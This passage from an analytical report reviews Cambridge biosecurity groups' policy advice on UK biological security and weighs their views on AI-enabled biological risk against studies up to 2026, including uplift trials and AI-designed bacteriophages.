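In its September 2019 response to Defra's consultation on widespread invasive species, BioRISC criticised the department for proposing few specific methods of control. It sent written evidence on risk planning to a House of Lords committee in January 2021, and Rhodes gave the committee oral evidence the following month.

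The most developed set of proposals was the joint submission of March 2022, which BioRISC and CSER wrote with researchers from Bath, Bradford and London Metropolitan universities. The Cabinet Office was collecting evidence for a new Biological Security Strategy to replace the 2018 one. Hobson and colleagues made four main recommendations:

- create a national body to coordinate biological security
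- give academics and civil society a continuing role in making and carrying out the strategy
- teach more scientists and policy makers about biosecurity and bioethics
- treat biological security as connected to environmental damage and climate change

The coordinating body would have a steering committee, an administrative office, a group working on the national strategy, expert groups on emerging technologies, and an office for outreach to industry and researchers. It would run regular horizon scans and could use solution scans when starting work on a policy. The Joint Committee and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already called for a national centre. Hobson and colleagues put more weight on involving people outside government and on assessing new technologies continuously.

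The submission recommended methods that its authors had developed, and they offered to review how UK biological security had changed since 2018. Some of the advice would therefore have created work for them, so the Cabinet Office had reason to compare their methods with alternatives. That doesn't make the advice wrong, since the government would naturally ask people with experience of horizon scanning how to do it.

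### What the government did next

The participants at the 2023 workshop complained that the 2018 Strategy had no coordinating body and no detailed plans for implementation or financing. They did not all agree that a national strategy needed this much detail, and they discussed whether it would be better to state broad principles and let departments pursue them in their own ways.

The UK government published its new Strategy in June 2023. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) gives the first two years' results, and the July 2026 report updates them. The table compares these results with what the Cambridge groups had asked for.

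| Gap identified in 2022 or 2023 | Government action reported by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordinating body | A Cabinet Office unit, a lead minister and quarterly meetings of senior officials |
| Implementation plan | 15 outcomes, each with responsible departments or units, and an internal system to monitor progress |
| Financing | A review of biosecurity spending across government and over £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres |
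| Role for outside experts | An advisory panel on responsible innovation that meets quarterly |
| Biosecurity education | Planned outreach to secondary schools and a NATO course for non-specialists |

The government has largely addressed the complaint about coordination, although through a unit in the Cabinet Office rather than the more open body the submission described. It also has a much clearer plan than it did in 2018. The financing is harder to assess. Most of the £1.83 billion is for laboratory sites, including £1 billion for animal and plant health facilities at Weybridge and £580 million for Porton Down, the defence research laboratory. Britain may well need these buildings, but the money spent on them won't fund the rest of the Strategy.

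The government has done less to share control with outsiders. The advisory panel includes people from industry, universities and think tanks, but it concentrates on engineering biology and has no power over the Strategy as a whole. The 2022 submission called for academics and civil society to assess progress independently, but the government monitors progress internally. Ministers said in July 2026 that they were on track to meet all their medium-term commitments by 2028, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Education is probably the largest gap. Hobson and colleagues wanted sustained training for many thousands of life scientists, which a school outreach scheme does not provide.

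The changes that match BioRISC's and CSER's advice cannot be credited to either group. Two other bodies had called for a central organisation before the 2022 submission, and Covid-19 had given ministers a strong reason to improve coordination. The workshop can have had very little effect on the new Strategy. CSER's *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) dates the workshop's report to 20 June 2023, the same month the Strategy came out. The 2022 submission came early enough to have an influence, but nobody in government seems to have said that it did.

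The government also shares some of Cambridge's aims for the BWC. British diplomats have pressed for the scientific review mechanism, and the July 2026 report recorded provisional agreement on most proposals to strengthen the treaty. But Britain had already told the 2022 review conference, months before the Cambridge workshop, that such a mechanism was essential. The Starmer government, which published the 2026 report, has since left office, so its plans for the coming year may change.

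### Browne, the Lords and the insurers

Through Browne, BioRISC could raise its subjects in Parliament without waiting for an inquiry. In the Lords debate of 15 May 2019, he argued that governments publish national strategies only for threats that deserve them. Lord Gardiner assured him of Defra's interest and said that Nicola Spence, the chief plant health officer, would join the launch discussion in July, which she did. His reply is good evidence that one department was paying attention, but it committed Defra only to taking part in the discussion.

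Browne spoke or submitted questions on related subjects on at least seven days in June and July 2020, according to St Catharine's College. He raised the National Risk Register, the government's public list of major dangers, several times, and asked about the absence of the ministerial committee on threats, hazards and resilience. He also raised international biodiversity targets and *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees and many other plants. This range fits BioRISC's broad idea of biosecurity. The College names no policy that changed as a result.

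On 13 July 2020 Browne raised insurance against pandemics, a subject related to his talks with Pool Re, the terrorism insurance scheme, which was also interested in biological risks more generally. A bomb usually damages a limited area, so an insurer can estimate its worst loss and spread the cost among many customers. A contagious disease could produce claims across the whole country at once, and investigators might take months to establish whether an outbreak was an attack, which an insurer that covers only terrorism would need to know. The College reported that the talks led to a major conference in 2021, but mentioned no new cover or change in Pool Re's terms.

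### Who gets a hearing

Unlike most small research groups, BioRISC has a former defence secretary who can question ministers and arrange meetings with insurers. Participants at the 2023 workshop worried about this sort of advantage. Officials told them that informal conversations with outside experts were valuable, but these were open mainly to people who already had some access. Government documents often gave no contact details, so inviting the right official to a workshop could require knowing someone first. Officials often attended because of a chance meeting.

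Klein and colleagues warned that policy could end up reflecting the views of a small group of "usual suspects". Their own workshop illustrates the problem, as its participants included three co-authors of the 2022 submission, a former head of the Foreign Office's arms control research unit and only one serving British official. Anyone can respond to a formal call for evidence, but contributors rarely learn what difference their advice made. Researchers with personal contacts probably get a faster hearing, which helps BioRISC and CSER but disadvantages equally good researchers elsewhere.

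## What have researchers around BioRISC said about AI and biology, and does it hold in 2026?

BioRISC does not seem to have published anything in its own name on the risks of AI in biology. St Catharine's College mentions machine learning once on the initiative's project page, as a way to collect evidence on invasive plants faster. Kemp and colleagues do not mention AI in any of their 80 questions for UK biological security, although some cover closely related issues. One is how to assess the potential for misuse when different technologies intersect. Another is what tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to pass on in writing, means for misuse. Hobson and colleagues mentioned AI in the main text of the March 2022 joint submission only when quoting a World Health Organization draft, which listed it among the fields converging with the life sciences.

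BioRISC's scientists have written about AI elsewhere, mainly as a tool for conservation. Sutherland co-wrote a horizon scan, *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, with Reynolds, Beery and colleagues. He and Alec Christie also worked with Iyer and colleagues on *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (2025), which tested how well ten language models could answer questions from a conservation database. That paper does not list BioRISC among its affiliations.

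The Cambridge group's views on AI as a biological danger come from the two bioengineering scans and from later work at CSER. Only the 2020 scan was done jointly with BioRISC.

### What the scans expected

The 2017 list included automated tools for designing and testing biological systems, which the participants placed five to ten years away. Wintle and colleagues expected AI software to design and analyse experiments, and technicians or robots to carry them out on its instructions. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a very similar setup, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The project cut the cost of one method of making proteins by 40%.

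That forecast was good on both substance and timing, but Wintle and colleagues treated automation almost entirely as an economic matter. They thought it would reduce the need for specialist skills and so help countries with less biotechnology catch up. They did not mention misuse in the entry, although most of the current worry about AI and biological weapons is about this same reduced need for skill.

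A separate 2017 entry, also with a timeframe of five to ten years, covered information security in automated laboratories. It described how someone could alter a digital DNA sequence so that researchers unknowingly made a harmful organism, or sabotage vaccine production by attacking a database. Researchers at the University of Washington had already shown that a strand of DNA could carry an attack on sequencing software, but only after they added a weakness to the software themselves. Specialists now take the subject seriously, but there seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker causing harm in these ways. It's hard to call the forecast right or wrong because it gave no estimate of how likely the attacks were.

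The 2020 scan returned to automation through "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers who order them over the internet. Kemp and colleagues expected these to matter within five years and warned that the laboratory may never ask why a customer wants an experiment done. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a 2024 review, called for better security in connected laboratories, including cloud labs. It also recommended assessing users' intent, but as a way to secure digitised biological data and material. Experts have since extended the concern to AI. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* lists automated, AI-enabled cloud labs among the possible future routes to making biological weapons remotely.

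The scan's best forecast was probably on protein design, also within five years. Machine learning was getting much better at predicting a protein's structure, and Kemp and colleagues thought it could lead to a "revolution" in designing proteins to do a chosen job. Six months after the paper came out, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted structures far more accurately than any rival in the field's main contest. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on protein design and structure prediction. The participants had correctly picked out signs that were already visible in 2019.

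Designing for function has been harder than predicting structure. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 paper, says that scientists have collected data on biological sequences and structures, but that a shortage of data on their functions still limits the models. Kemp and colleagues had also warned that protein design might produce more lethal agents or make toxins easier to obtain. Specialists now consider this one of the more realistic ways to misuse AI in biology.

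The 2020 list put the convergence of human genomics with computing five to ten years away. Much of that entry concerned privacy, including the hope that blockchain (a shared ledger that is difficult to alter) might protect people's genetic data. In the largest known privacy failure since then, in 2023, attackers used an ordinary method, stolen passwords, to reach data on about 6.9 million customers of the DNA testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

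Neither list had an entry on general chatbots, which now dominate the debate. The participants were looking for developments in bioengineering, but the most disruptive one came from outside the field. Kemp and colleagues recognised this weakness in general terms, and wanted future scans to include experts from a wider range of technologies so that nobody would miss the overlaps between fields.

### Which kind of AI, and who would use it?

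CSER's fullest public statement on AI and biology is an essay by Lalitha Sundaram, *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, on the university's engineering biology website. It is undated but cites a report from March 2025. Sundaram has advised the government on such questions since 2023 as a member of its Biosecurity Leadership Council, according to the University of Cambridge. Her essay mentions a series of CSER seminars on AI and the life sciences, covering technical questions, national perspectives and evaluations, and options for international governance. CSER does not seem to have published the seminars' dates or speakers.

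Sundaram wants people to say which kind of AI they mean, partly to stop them giving it "near-magical qualities". Chatbots answer questions and give advice on almost anything, while biological design tools are specialised models that, for example, propose new proteins. Sandbrink (2023) had already made this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, and argued that chatbots might remove some of the barriers that had held back earlier weapons programmes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that specialists at a June 2025 roundtable made much the same distinction. Some emphasised that chatbots could give more people relevant knowledge, and others that design tools could let skilled people cause more harm than before.

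The distinction between chatbots and design tools is still useful, because a rule that suits one may have no effect on the other. But it has become less clear, since in the GPT-5 project a general model did work that would once have needed specialised software and a trained scientist. A regulator who dealt with the two separately could miss the risk from a chatbot that operates design tools.

Sundaram then asks which stage of weapons development AI would help with, and who would benefit. Past programmes involved many steps, and a tool that speeds up one of them may leave the others just as hard. The benefit also depends on what people can already do and on their "absorptive capacity", their ability to use new knowledge. A state laboratory might gain a lot from a design tool that would be useless to an amateur.

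Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also thinks it matters who uses AI, but he is much more alarmed. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, he argued that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biology and that the field had focused on the wrong threat actors. He said people should worry about AI helping even a state like Russia build something worse than anything yet seen.

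Almost all the controlled studies of uplift, the extra capability that AI gives a person, have tested novices, so they provide very little evidence about Moulange's concern. Researchers can recruit a hundred students and count how many complete a task, but they can't do the same with state weapons programmes. A reassuring result about novices might mislead policy makers if the larger danger comes from experts.

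### Can a chatbot teach laboratory skill?

Sundaram's essay mainly argues that written instructions are unlikely to be enough to make a usable biological weapon. Designs need repeated testing in the real world, and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. A beginner may follow every step and still fail because of something an experienced scientist would notice without thinking. Sundaram complains that assessments of biological weapons have often overlooked this, even though scholars have written about it for decades.

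She doesn't treat the barrier as permanent. Better interactive training could teach more practical skill than a list of instructions does, and standardised and automated laboratories could reduce the skill needed. Scientists want both for good reasons, including safety and more reproducible results.

The research available to Sundaram was thin. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams planned hypothetical attacks with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot made little difference compared with ordinary internet searching. Sundaram nevertheless concludes from RAND's work that AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge. She may be right, but the exercise was poor evidence for this because nobody in it did laboratory work.

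*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) was more sceptical. It reviewed the studies of both chatbots and biological tools and found many of them speculative or weak in their methods. It concluded that the systems of the time did not pose an immediate risk, but developers have since far surpassed those models. The criticism of methods has held up better, and several newer studies have tried to address it.

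The results of the Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, challenged the idea that chatbots can't provide practical knowledge. Its 322 questions are about solving problems that come up in virology laboratories, and many include images. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, even with internet access. The best model scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

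This weakens part of Sundaram's argument. Some of the knowledge that specialists had called tacit can evidently be put into words, because a model trained largely on text could supply it. But the test measured answers to questions, and a person using the model must still recognise the problem, describe it properly and carry out the solution by hand.

Later studies examined people using the models, and their results depend heavily on the task:

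| Study | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Wrote plans for a hypothetical weapons effort | People with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | Solved biology problems on a computer | Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet |
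| Active Site's laboratory trial (2026) | Attempted a series of practical laboratory tasks | About 5% of those with models completed the core series, against 7% of those with only the internet |

The laboratory trial is the most relevant to tacit knowledge. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without chatbots. The two groups' completion rates did not differ significantly. Those with chatbots did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty around that estimate included both a slight harm and a large benefit.

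A sceptic can reasonably take this as support for Sundaram. The models gave people a large advantage in on-screen tasks, but most of it disappeared in laboratory work. However, fewer than ten participants completed the core series, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those available in December 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence that current models provide little uplift.

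The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts published in February, noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The experts also found it hard to assess how much material barriers still held people back. Sundaram's claim that laboratory work remains a barrier has held up in tests so far, but the evidence for it now comes from one fairly small trial of older models. Her argument is considerably weaker where the obstacle is knowing what to do next.

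### Can AI design a virus?

Sundaram based her account of design tools on a March 2025 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. They judged that AI tools already available or coming soon could help to design biological molecules, including toxins, but could not modify a known pathogen to make it more dangerous or design a new virus from scratch. The National Academies knew of no datasets that could be used to train a suitable model for either of the latter two tasks.

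Part of that assessment soon became outdated. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to 80,000 Hours, they had further trained a version of the Evo 2 model on about 15,000 bacteriophage genomes. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

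Moulange counts this among the milestones that make AI-enabled biological risk more than theoretical. The result shows that a model can design a complete, working viral genome. Only six months earlier, a National Academies report had judged virus design to be beyond AI's reach, so the report is now out of date on that point.

But the bacteriophages don't refute the report's conclusions about dangerous human viruses. The researchers started from a small virus that biologists had studied for decades and that cannot infect people, and they had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the model's original training data. Designing a simple bacteriophage doesn't show that an AI system could predict how a much more complicated virus would behave in a human body.

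The experiment also supports Sundaram's point about physical testing. About 95% of the tested designs failed, and the researchers could find the successful ones only by making and growing them. The National Academies had warned that better design tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical one. A well-equipped laboratory can still work with a 5% success rate. Testing is a much greater obstacle to an amateur than to the skilled groups that worry Moulange.

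People often disagree about design tools because some are judging present systems and others the direction of progress. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* states that the security risk is as severe as the civilian benefits are substantial. A sceptic can answer that nobody has shown an AI-designed virus that threatens people. These views can both be right, and governments need to prepare before anyone demonstrates such a virus.

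### Does the treaty cover AI?

Sundaram argues that the BWC applies whether or not anyone uses AI, because of its general purpose criterion. A state that used an AI design tool to develop a biological weapon would still break the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is relevant too, because it also covers toxins. One of the earliest warnings about AI in this field, from 2022, concerned a drug discovery model that could propose toxic chemicals, although critics questioned how useful its suggestions would be in practice.

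This answer is sound, and new models don't change it, but it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. A company that releases a design tool for medical research has no hostile purpose, so it isn't developing a weapon, and the BWC doesn't specify what the company should test or which users it should refuse. The treaty binds states, which have to prevent misuse through their own laws. As Kemp and colleagues pointed out in the 80 questions paper, many members lack effective national measures.

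The BWC also needs a way to keep up with the technology. The secretariat of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been examining the effects of AI. Sundaram describes the BWC's Working Group as a mechanism for scientific review, but the group had only been negotiating over whether to create one.

She is more hopeful about AI as a defensive tool. It might help to detect an outbreak, trace an attack to its source, check whether states are complying with the treaties, or develop treatments. These uses are plausible, but her essay gives no examples of AI doing any of them for either convention. Verification would be especially hard to improve with software alone, because the BWC has no inspectors to collect evidence or act on the results. Moulange also wants more investment in defensive technologies, though the two differ in how alarmed they are.

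Sundaram's last question is who would want to use a biological weapon, and why. Capability tests don't measure motive, and a large rise in capability might cause little harm if hardly anyone wanted to use it. She adds that AI could also change motives. People already use it to shape opinion about health, and similar campaigns might persuade a government or its public that biological weapons are useful or necessary, which would weaken the norm against them. Researchers have studied the motives behind past state programmes, but there is much less evidence on how AI might influence future ones.
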